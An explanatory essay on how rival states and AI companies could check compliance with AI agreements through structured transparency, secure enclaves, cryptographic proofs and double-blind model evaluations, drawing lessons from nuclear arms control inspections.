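# AI-enabled structured transparency and verification as a basis for mutual security

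## What problem would mutual verification solve?

In arms control and now in AI policy, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a commitment. It is mutual when each side checks the other. Governments that limit a weapon or technology by treaty tend to want mutual verification but also dislike it, because an inspector who sees enough to catch a violation often sees military or commercial secrets too. Structured transparency refers to ways around this problem in which the parties control who can learn what, when, and for what use, so that one can share a needed fact without the data around it. Several groups of researchers now propose such arrangements for artificial intelligence, with cryptography, monitored hardware and AI systems doing much of the checking. They hope this would let rival states and rival companies hold back from dangerous steps without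 having to take one another's word.

### The security dilemma

The underlying problem is much older than AI. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives a classic account of it. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each state looks after its own safety, and many of the steps it takes to do so make other states less safe. Those states respond, and everyone can end up poorer and in more danger even if nobody ever meant to attack.

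One of Jervis's examples is a British army memo of 1903 about a railway from Quetta, in British India, towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo argued that if only Britain built a railway, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but that was still far better than letting Russia build alone. The memo therefore concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that it never mentions the possibility that neither side builds. It also treats a British railway as defensive and a Russian one as offensive, which illustrates the security dilemma. Britain could have relied on a Russian promise not to build only to the extent that it could check whether Russia was keeping it.

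Jervis models such situations with two simple games. In the Stag Hunt, both players like joint restraint best, and each abandons it only out of fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to arm while the other holds back, so temptation adds to the fear. Good evidence of the other side's restraint is enough in a Stag Hunt, because a player who expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too. The same evidence doesn't help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who is sure that the other will hold back does best by arming.

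Verification helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if the game is repeated and a player who catches the other cheating can respond. Suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a year of mutual arming is worth 2, and a year of arming against a restrained rival is worth 4. Compared with mutual restraint, a government that cheats gains 1 for each year the cheating stays hidden and loses 1 for each year after discovery, when both sides arm. Over a ten-year horizon, cheating leaves it better off only if the cheating stays hidden for more than five years. Restraint is therefore the better policy if a check would uncover cheating in year two, but not if it would do so only in year eight.

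The security dilemma also depends on how badly a state suffers if its rival exploits it, which Jervis considers the strongest driver. A state that can survive being cheated for a while can wait to see what its rival does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign. Early warning makes waiting somewhat safer, but evidence of a rival's conduct this year can't guarantee its conduct next year, because leaders change their minds and new ones come to power.

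### What there is to see in AI

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that without verification, states may be unable to reach deals they would otherwise like. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, considers a state that takes precautions before others do. If careless development could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or produce a system that nobody controls, that state still faces those hazards from everyone else's systems, and it has weakened its own industry. The paper interprets the retreat of American and Chinese lawmakers from stricter AI rules as partly a result of fear of falling behind.

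Only some parts of AI development are as hard to hide as a railway, and a few basic terms explain why. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of learned numbers. Developers produce them by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit data. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Both training and inference take compute, or processing power, which developers of the most capable models get from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres.

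The unit of total compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the length of the run in seconds, and the share of the chips' capacity actually used. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second could do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days at full capacity, and about 3 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40%. A verifier who knows only how many chips a company owns, and of what type, can therefore calculate an upper limit on the training compute those chips could have supplied in ninety days.

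Most verification proposals start from hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that people can easily copy and share data and algorithms, while chips are physical objects that a verifier can count and a government can restrict. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade, which makes the largest projects harder to conceal.

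Satellite images and intelligence work can reveal the broad shape of a rival's programme, such as its investment in chips and power supply. But according to Harack and colleagues, they cannot give reliable, continuing access to the details of the computations. The owner wants to protect those details most. A developer that opened its files to a foreign inspector could quickly lose the product of the whole effort, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

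### Where the proposal comes from

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, proposed the most ambitious version of the idea. In a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services, he thought it more likely, or at least readily achievable, that AI services would come before the single superhuman agent with its own goals that people commonly expect to meet first. Each service would perform a bounded task on request, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and together they would cover almost anything people want done. People who later confronted a dangerous agent would then already have planning and security services of comparable skill. An agent's abilities, however impressive by present standards, give it overwhelming power only if nobody else has similar ones.

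Drexler derived from this a route to what he called defensive stability. Well before the dangerous systems exist, teams would use AI to design attacks and defences against one another, in simulations tilted in the attackers' favour. Defenders would then deploy the defences that survived, with resources to spare. They would monitor physical activity closely enough to establish the most that any untrusted actor could be preparing, and keep enough force or other means ready to block it. The scheme does not depend on knowing what a hostile actor wants, or on giving an all-powerful AI agent the right values.

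This approach depends on nobody opposing the preparation. That is a fair assumption when the threat is a rogue agent that does not exist yet, but not when it is rival governments, which already exist and would have AI services of their own. One government's lavish "defensive" deployment could look threatening to another, much as the Quetta railway might have looked from St Petersburg. Drexler notes in the same report that nominally defensive systems have offensive potential, that deterrence itself relies on offensive weapons, and that the result is the familiar arms race. He proposes impartial security services as the desirable end state but does not explain how mutually suspicious powers would get there.

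Drexler has since tried to fill that gap in essays for his series *AI Prospects*. *Security without Dystopia* (2024) argues that even hostile states can gain by revealing selected facts while keeping the rest secret, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to restricted overflights and inspections of missile sites. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) adds that AI could make it faster to build both defensive systems and the means to verify them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on the series, argues that a durable escape from the security dilemma requires effective defences and verification that others are not poised to strike.

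These requirements resemble two conditions under which Jervis expected the security dilemma to ease: defence has the advantage over attack, and a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. Verification matters most for the second condition. A data centre that designs vaccines may look identical from the air to one that designs pathogens, but a trustworthy report of what the chips did would let others tell them apart.

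Drexler also thinks the temptation to exploit a rival will shrink, because no competitor can be sure of winning an AI race and a secure share of a vastly larger economy should look better than a gamble on dominance. In Jervis's terms, this would turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into something closer to a Stag Hunt, where reassurance is enough. But the argument depends on governments coming to believe this, and a government that expects to win may not. Drexler allows, in a note to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that verification may not be strictly necessary, since deterrence has kept the nuclear peace without full transparency. He objects to relying on deterrence because it can fail catastrophically.

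The essays are strategic sketches, and they list complexity, reliability and trust as unsolved problems. The detailed engineering comes from other work, chiefly work like Baker and Harack's. It starts from chips, networks and people that exist now, and does not assume superhuman AI services.

### Provers, verifiers and declarations

Baker and colleagues take two terms from computer security. The prover is the company or government whose conduct is checked, and the verifier is the government body or third party that checks it. In a mutual arrangement, each state plays both roles. The prover first declares which large groups of chips it owns and what it used them for. The verifier then checks whether the declarations are correct (what they contain is true) and complete (they contain everything required).

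Suppose a company declares three data centres and ten training runs. To test correctness, the verifier checks whether each run happened as described. It must also check whether the runs obeyed the rules, since a company can accurately declare a run that used forbidden data. To test completeness, it looks for an eleventh run in the three known data centres, and for a fourth data centre that the company left out.

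A violator needs only one gap in verification. If the verifier would catch a false description, a forbidden run or an eleventh run 95% of the time, but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a rational cheat builds the hidden data centre, and the whole arrangement is about 30% effective. Baker and colleagues note an exception to this rule of thumb, since a cheat might also spread small violations across several of these areas so that together they amount to a large one.

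Proving that a declaration is complete is generally harder than proving that it is accurate, because a prover can produce records of a run that took place but has no comparable record of a run that did not. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) builds its account of enforcement around this problem. It argues that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must fall under a control regime, so somebody has to find the capacity that lies outside it. It also warns that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would increase the number of actors to look for.

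### The claims a verifier might check

Nobody can inspect a goal such as "safe AI development". Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, therefore ask how such goals can become concrete claims that an outsider can check. Across the various proposals, the main candidates are:

- how many AI chips exist, and where they are;
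- how much compute a training run used in total;
- whether a group of chips was doing training or inference;
- which model the chips ran;
- which data and code the developer used;
- which tests the model passed;
- which AI research is under way.

The last item comes from proposals to stop some kinds of progress altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Research is hard to monitor, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a verifier could watch the compute researchers need to test ideas and the small number of people who can push the frontier. It also expects research to be automated, which would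 make watching the people less useful.

How far an agreement could rely on any of these claims depends on what a verifier could establish and what that would be worth.

Experts disagree widely about how feasible verification is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert views on verification built into hardware ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but that five years of serious work would probably change this. Even then, they expect only limited verifiability for AI-enabled weapons.

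A verifier might prove that a developer trained a model with fewer FLOP than an agreed limit, and the model might still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules that would serve the policy goal to separate work. Even a well-chosen rule reduces the fear that Jervis described only if the other side learns of a violation while it can still do something about it.

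## How can one party check another without seeing everything?

People used structured transparency long before it had that name. With a secret ballot, the public learns how many votes each candidate received, but not who voted for whom. A bomb-sniffing dog can show that a suitcase is safe without anyone opening it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives both examples and sets out a general framework for such arrangements. Drexler suggested the name.

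The framework covers only how to enforce a decision about who may learn what, so its tools would enforce a bad decision as well as a good one.

### Three obstacles

The most basic obstacle is the copy problem, which is that whoever receives information can usually do what they like with it. A regulator that gets a copy of a model's weights to run one safety test could also run the model for any other purpose, or have the copy stolen. The owner may be able to sue afterwards but has no technical way to prevent either.

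The bundling problem makes copying worse, because sharing one fact often means sharing others too. To check that a customer is old enough to enter, a doorman looks at a driver's licence, which also shows the customer's name and address. The customer could cut out the date of birth and show only that, but no doorman would accept it without the other details that make it believable.

A common remedy is to have a trusted third party, such as an auditor, look at everything and report only the answer. But the auditor knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so somebody has to oversee the auditor, and somebody else has to oversee the overseer. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. It is especially awkward between rival states, which may not be able to find a third party they both trust.

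In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) also describe an edit problem, which is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on. For example, a company could submit one model for an audit and then release a modified version.

### Five components

The framework divides the task of getting past these obstacles into five components:

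- Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. A postal service can carry a letter in a sealed envelope.
- Output privacy means that the recipient of a result cannot work backwards to the data behind it. A small firm that publishes its average salary before and after one person joins has no output privacy, because anyone who knows the number of staff can calculate the newcomer's pay.
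- Input verification means that the recipient can check where information came from, or some specific attribute of it. A signature on a letter does this.
- Output verification means that the recipient can check that the processing went as agreed. A tax auditor does this by retracing a company's payments to its employees.
- Flow governance means that nobody can change the arrangement without the consent of those who have a say in it. A safe-deposit box that opens only with two people's keys is a simple case.

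None of the five establishes that a declaration is complete, since even input verification applies only to records that the prover submits.

### What the tools cost and whom they leave one trusting

Each component has its own family of tools, many of them from cryptography.

| Tool | Component | What it does | Main cost | Whom or what one must still trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure multi-party computation | Input privacy, flow governance | Several parties compute a joint result without revealing their data | Many messages between the parties | That too many parties don't pool what they hold |
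| Homomorphic encryption | Input privacy | A computer works on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result | Heavy computation, even for simple tasks | Whoever holds the decryption key |
| Secure enclave | Input privacy, output verification | A sealed area of a chip hides data from the machine's owner and reports what software it runs | Little lost speed, but much expert review | The chip maker and the software inside |
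| Differential privacy | Output privacy | Random noise hides any one person's effect on a statistic | Less accurate answers | Whoever adds the noise |
| Digital signature | Input verification | Shows who issued data and that nobody has altered it since | Very little | The signer's honesty and care with the key |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Input and output verification | Proves a statement about hidden data and reveals nothing else | Heavy computation for large programs | That the hidden data is genuine |
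| Split keys | Flow governance | Access requires several keyholders to agree | Delay, and keyholders who refuse | That too few keyholders will conspire |

The arithmetic behind secure multi-party computation can be quite simple. Suppose companies A, B and C own 40, 25 and 60 thousand AI chips and want to reveal only the total. A splits its 40 into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, say 12, −50 and 78. It keeps the 12, sends −50 to B and sends 78 to C. B splits its 25 into 31 for A, 9 for itself and −15 for C. C splits its 60 into −20 for A, 44 for B and 36 for itself. Each company adds up the three numbers it now holds and publishes only the result, which is 23 for A, 3 for B and 99 for C. These add up to 125, the correct total. (Real systems draw the pieces from a much larger range, so that a single piece reveals nothing.)

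The example also shows why input privacy isn't enough. B and C can together subtract their own chips from 125 and learn that A has 40. And if A had claimed to own 30, the method would have produced a total of 115, with no sign that it was wrong.

Differential privacy limits that kind of subtraction. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, and an answer reveals very little about any one person. But the losses add up across answers, and ten such answers can have a combined ε of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. The method suits statistics about many people much better than a yes-or-no finding about one laboratory, because enough noise to hide the laboratory's result would also make the finding useless.

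Secure enclaves are the most practical of these tools for large AI models because they slow computation very little. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip, and NVIDIA says its current AI chips never expose the key to software or to the host machine. In the usual procedure, which Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) follows, a user first asks for an attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and what software it runs. The user sends encrypted data only if the statement matches what they expect.

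### Drexler's controls

In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler comes at the problem from the side of someone who runs a monitoring system and lists controls on what can leave it. The essay includes these:

- redaction, which strips out identifying details;
- query budgets, which cap how many questions an investigator may ask;
- query filters, which block some kinds of question altogether;
- time windows, which open data only for a set period or only after a delay;
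- pattern discovery, in which an AI system searches rich data in a sealed setting and reports only what it was told to look for;
- revocable permissions, which overseers can withdraw after abuse or widen after a warning, and which may require several keys.

A query budget makes sense because privacy losses in differential privacy add up. An answer that is harmless alone may become harmful when combined with the answers to a thousand variations on the same question. Redaction is weaker than it looks because, as Trask and colleagues note, someone with enough other data can sometimes identify people in "anonymised" records.

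Drexler would combine the controls. AI systems inside the boundary could follow any clue about, for example, a planned bombing, but report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could then ask a limited number of questions about that case, and strong evidence would let them learn more, much as a subpoena does. The difficulty is that the AI reader has to be both competent and trustworthy. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tests a modest version, in which a model in an enclave works on private inputs from several parties.

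These controls restrict what an investigator learns, but they don't check whether the data is genuine, which matters a great deal when the party under inspection supplies it.

### A regulator tests a secret model with secret questions

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a laboratory's new model will help people make nerve agents. The regulator has 1,000 secret test questions, and the laboratory has secret weights. If the laboratory saw the questions, it could train the model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the model would then pass without being safe. Both sides agree that a program will grade the answers and that the model passes if it gives dangerous help on five questions or fewer.

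The laboratory and the regulator start with flow governance. They set up an enclave that runs nothing until both have approved the code, and that erases everything and shuts down at the end. For output verification, each side requests an attestation from the enclave and checks that it is running the approved code. Each side then sends in its material encrypted, which provides input privacy because the laboratory cannot read the regulator's questions and the regulator cannot read the laboratory's weights.

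Input verification has to stop the laboratory from submitting a safer model than the one it intends to release. The laboratory therefore publishes a commitment to the release model beforehand, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights that would no longer match if anyone changed them. The enclave computes the fingerprint of the weights it receives and compares it with the published one. The regulator can commit to its questions in the same way, so that it can't substitute harder ones later. Some commercial services already let customers check versions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a policy that specifies the approved model and software. Proving that customers later get the tested model requires further checks.

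Output privacy depends on what the enclave releases. A "pass" or "fail" result carries one bit of information, while the exact number of dangerous answers, from 0 to 1,000, could carry almost ten. The full text of the answers would carry far more, and with enough answers the regulator could train an imitation of the model. The laboratory shouldn't receive question-by-question results either, because they could reveal what the questions were about. The two sides also need a query budget, which limits how many times the test can be run. Without one, the regulator could rerun the test, changing one question each time, and work out how the model responded to individual questions.

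### The trials so far

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this arrangement with AI companies and safety institutes. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the computation and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The tester could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

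*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that placed real secrets in an enclave that year. The tests evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google DeepMind model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditor, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

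The hardest problem was checking the code, which can itself be a trade secret. Each side needs to know that the other's code won't leak its secrets from the enclave. OpenMined's software lets a party hide parts of its code if an automatic check shows that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Google would have had to rebuild the model's software from open-source parts to pass this check completely. The project team judged that too much work, so some code went unchecked, which AVERI accepted.

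The technical report describes other gaps. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Yet Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A safer claim is that Google could not see them if its unchecked code and its attestation service behaved as described. That may be good enough for an auditor working with a willing company, but it would hardly satisfy the Chinese government if it were testing an American model on American chips in an American company's cloud.

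The trial also produced no public evidence of how safe Gemini is. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. AVERI therefore saw whole answers rather than only a pass or fail result. This did Google little harm, since anyone can question a public model, but it might matter for an unreleased one.

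AVERI's test fitted on a single chip, but the largest models need many, and OpenMined warns in its account of the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Speed seems to be a smaller worry. The 2026 report cites an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% for the extra computation and, like the earlier pilot, finds that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck.

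Someone also has to check the enclave. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google service that processes users' data in protected hardware, but the review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform. Trask and colleagues (2020) hoped that technical tools would solve the recursive oversight problem by letting an auditor verify data without seeing it. In these trials, the tools removed the need for an auditor who sees everything, but the parties relied on chip makers, cloud companies and code reviewers instead.

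### Where privacy and verification conflict

Hiding information usually makes it harder to trust, but cryptography can get around this in the case of the driver's licence. The licensing office signs each fact on the card separately, and the customer uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the signed date of birth makes them old enough, without revealing the date. This works because the doorman already trusts the licensing office. Rival states have no such office to sign their records, so a verifier needs another reason to believe the hidden data is genuine. Physicists who study nuclear warhead inspections face the same problem and have borrowed ideas from zero-knowledge proofs.

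A verifier that receives only a narrow answer also learns nothing beyond the question someone thought to ask. An auditor who reads a company's whole ledger may find a fraud that nobody suspected, which a simple "pass" would not reveal. And if the enclave returns a strange result, neither side can look inside to see whether a bug or cheating caused it. The parties could agree to release more detail in such cases, but a verifier that wanted the secrets would then have a reason to claim that a result looked strange.

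Trask and colleagues concede in the 2020 framework that the copy problem "can never truly be solved". A verifier has to learn something, and can then repeat it. The tools reduce how much it can repeat. In the nerve-agent example, they reduce it from a complete set of weights to one bit. Even that bit may be sensitive, since a hostile government that learns a rival's model failed the test also learns that the model might be worth stealing. If an enclave leaks the weights once, nobody can recall the copies. The framework relies on laws and social pressure to deter the misuse that technology can't prevent, but no court can reliably make a rival state delete what it has learned.

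## What did nuclear inspections achieve with limited disclosure?

Nuclear arms control is the longest test of whether rivals can check each other while keeping most of their secrets. Baker, who later led the RAND paper, reviews more than fifty years of it in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The first agreements allowed no visits. When the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles in the SALT I agreements of 1972, the Soviet side rejected inspections because it feared espionage. Both sides relied on national technical means, the monitoring a state does by itself from outside, such as by satellite.

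### Counting missiles

Inspections began with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I (1991) and New START (2010) extended them to long-range weapons. Under all three treaties, each side told the other where its missiles were and let inspectors visit some of the declared sites. Annual quotas ranged from 10 to 28 visits, and the inspectors' work was mostly counting and measuring.

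A few visits could be useful because the declarations were so detailed. If Russia had declared only a national total, American inspectors would have had to visit many bases to disprove it. Because Russia declared a number for each base, a visit to just one could expose a lie. Inspectors gave little notice, so a base commander had little time to hide any discrepancy.

New START also limited warheads. During an inspection, the host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the objects inside, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. At three missile assembly plants, the INF Treaty and START I used portal monitoring instead. Thirty foreign monitors lived beside a plant and never went in. They watched the fence and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. New START dropped this arrangement,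 reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the INF Treaty. Baker finds only one allegation of a serious secret violation across the three treaties, that Russia had developed a missile the INF Treaty banned. The United States made the accusation about five years after development began and, it seems, about two years before testing ended. Five years later, American officials still put the number of deployed missiles below 100, so the warning probably came early enough. But it did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States left the treaty.

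START I also let a country suspend almost the whole inspection system while it dispersed its forces for protection in a crisis, so the checks could stop when the two sides feared each other most.

### Overflights and a shared nuclear test

In 1992, NATO members and former Warsaw Pact members signed the Open Skies Treaty, which let each party fly unarmed aircraft over the others' territory. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to recognise a vehicle but not to study it closely, and anything indoors stayed hidden. The United States learned little from the flights that it could not learn from its satellites, but smaller countries gained evidence of their own. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

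The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower dispute. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves recorded far away, whose strength depends partly on the rock at the test site. President Reagan accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Each country then let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The American team measured how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb and compared the result with seismic readings. The visitors learned the size of the explosion and something about the rock, but not how the bomb worked. The two governments agreed on new verification rules and brought the treaty into force in 1990.

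### Proving that a warhead is a warhead

A limit on deployed warheads doesn't require proof that each one is real, because a state that mounted a dummy would only use up its own allowance. But if a treaty requires states to dismantle warheads, a state could cheat by handing over dummies and keeping the real ones. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* notes that negotiators had not yet dealt with how to check the warheads themselves, partly because a check might expose classified information.

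The older approach uses an information barrier. A detector measures the warhead inside a closed system, a computer compares the result with an agreed standard, and a lamp shows green for a match or red for a mismatch. Nobody sees the measurement, but the host has to be sure that the system doesn't store or leak it, and the inspector has to be sure that the lamp doesn't show green whatever the system measures. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder for either side to approve. A secure enclave is in effect an information barrier on a chip, so it has much the same problem.

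The same three researchers developed a way to avoid recording the secret at all, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead onto detectors that need no electronics. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny liquid droplets, some of which turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay, so a detector adds up everything it has been exposed to. An inspection goes as follows:

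1. The two sides agree on a total for each detector, for example 1,200 bubbles, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in its way.
2. The host privately works out how many bubbles the beam would produce behind a genuine warhead, and preloads each detector with the difference. Where the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles, the host preloads 700.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the item under test and which goes behind a reference warhead known to be genuine.
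4. The host exposes both items to the beam, and both sides count the bubbles.

A genuine item brings every detector to a reading of about 1,200. The inspector could have predicted this result without measuring a warhead, so it reveals nothing about the design. A fake that differs enough from a genuine item makes some detectors read too high or too low.

The random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything either. These counts typically vary by about the square root of their average. If the host could preload exactly 700 bubbles, only the other 500 would vary, and an inspector who saw enough readings could work out the 500 from how much the totals varied. The host therefore makes the preload with a neutron beam too, so that it has its own scatter and the total varies just as it would with no warhead.

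A dishonest host might bring a fake and a preload that matches it. The random choice in step 3 is meant to prevent this. With one test item and one reference, the matching preload ends up behind the fake only half the time, so a cheating host would escape detection in five independent rounds about 3% of the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatched reading is no longer flat and can reveal something about the real design.

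The comparison depends on the reference warhead being genuine, since a fake reference would match other fakes. One suggestion is to take the reference from a missile in active service that the inspector picks, because a state is unlikely to rely on fake warheads for its defense. Inspectors would then have to keep track of the warhead until the test.

The 2014 results came from calculations. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested a working version on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, using seven detectors, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. The matching pattern gave a flat reading, within the expected scatter. The system easily detected three fakes, which had the pattern reversed, a steel cube added or a steel cube removed. The result was much weaker for a fourth, in which an aluminium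 cube replaced a steel one. A genuine item would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time, so a test that allowed 5% false alarms would have caught this fake, but one that allowed only 1% would have passed it.

Philippe and colleagues say that more bubbles or repeated tests would help. They also calculate that with ten items, one of which is the reference, the host's best plan is to submit nine fakes with nine matching preloads. If a mismatched item passes the test 10% of the time, this plan goes undetected 19% of the time, and further rounds reduce that figure.

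The experiment used no nuclear material. A fake warhead could have the right shape but contain the wrong isotope of uranium or plutonium, and testing with one neutron energy may not reveal the difference. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) addresses this problem with a different method, which relies on each isotope absorbing photons at its own set of energies. No treaty has used either method.

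### What nobody declared

Even a perfect warhead test can't assess warheads that a state never presents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons don't make them, learned about this kind of gap in Iraq.

Since the early 1970s, these states have had to declare their nuclear material and let the agency check the accounts. Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, and leave behind seals and cameras. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. Random sampling makes this practical. If a state has taken material from one can in twenty, checking 45 cans at random will find at least one of them about 90% of the time, even in a very large store. Host officials escort the inspectors, and the agency keeps what it learns confidential. In 1998 the agency reported that there had been no substantiated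 leak of this information since 1970.

Baker finds no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. Iraq instead built secret facilities, some in buildings next to declared ones, and came close to making a weapon. The outside world discovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same type of agreement, which covered only what a state declared. The negotiators of that agreement had thought intelligence agencies would find any secret plants, and that states would never let inspectors go wherever they liked.

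The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that requires states to declare more, including factories that make centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit almost any location, with some qualifications, to wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. At three sites in Iran, they found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. But the agency still relies on others to tell it where to look. It has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states. Tips from intelligence agencies mainly prompted three of the investigations, and in the fourth state, Iraq, the agency had special powers after the war. For 2021, the agency had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol in force were free of undeclared activity.

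The Soviet biological weapons programme went undetected for longer and was much larger. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the former director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. American and British teams visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts still denied that the programme existed. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Inspections might have helped, but vaccine and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment.

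### The end of New START

Inspections also end when a government decides to stop them. New START inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, Russia formally closed its sites to inspection. It complained that sanctions and visa problems kept its own inspectors from reaching American sites, according to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026). In 2023 Russia also stopped exchanging data, though both sides said they still observed the treaty's limits.

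The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending its cap of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side. President Trump said that it was being "grossly violated". But Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) also quotes an American official, Thomas DiNanno, who objected that the treaty did not cover China's arsenal or Russia's shorter-range weapons. Better inspections would not have resolved that objection.

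Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warns in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that without limits or checks, each side may load hundreds more warheads onto its missiles for fear that the other is doing so. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. American and Russian inspectors no longer count each other's missiles, though satellites still monitor the missile bases, a global network of about 300 sensor stations still checks for nuclear tests, and the IAEA still inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

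### What carries over to AI chips

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic about rules on AI training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, information at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. The strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so an incomplete system for chips could be worth building if governments can easily extend it later. Those strongest systems have no known major failures, but few states are known to have tried to defeat them, and a violation that stayed secret wouldn't appear in the record.

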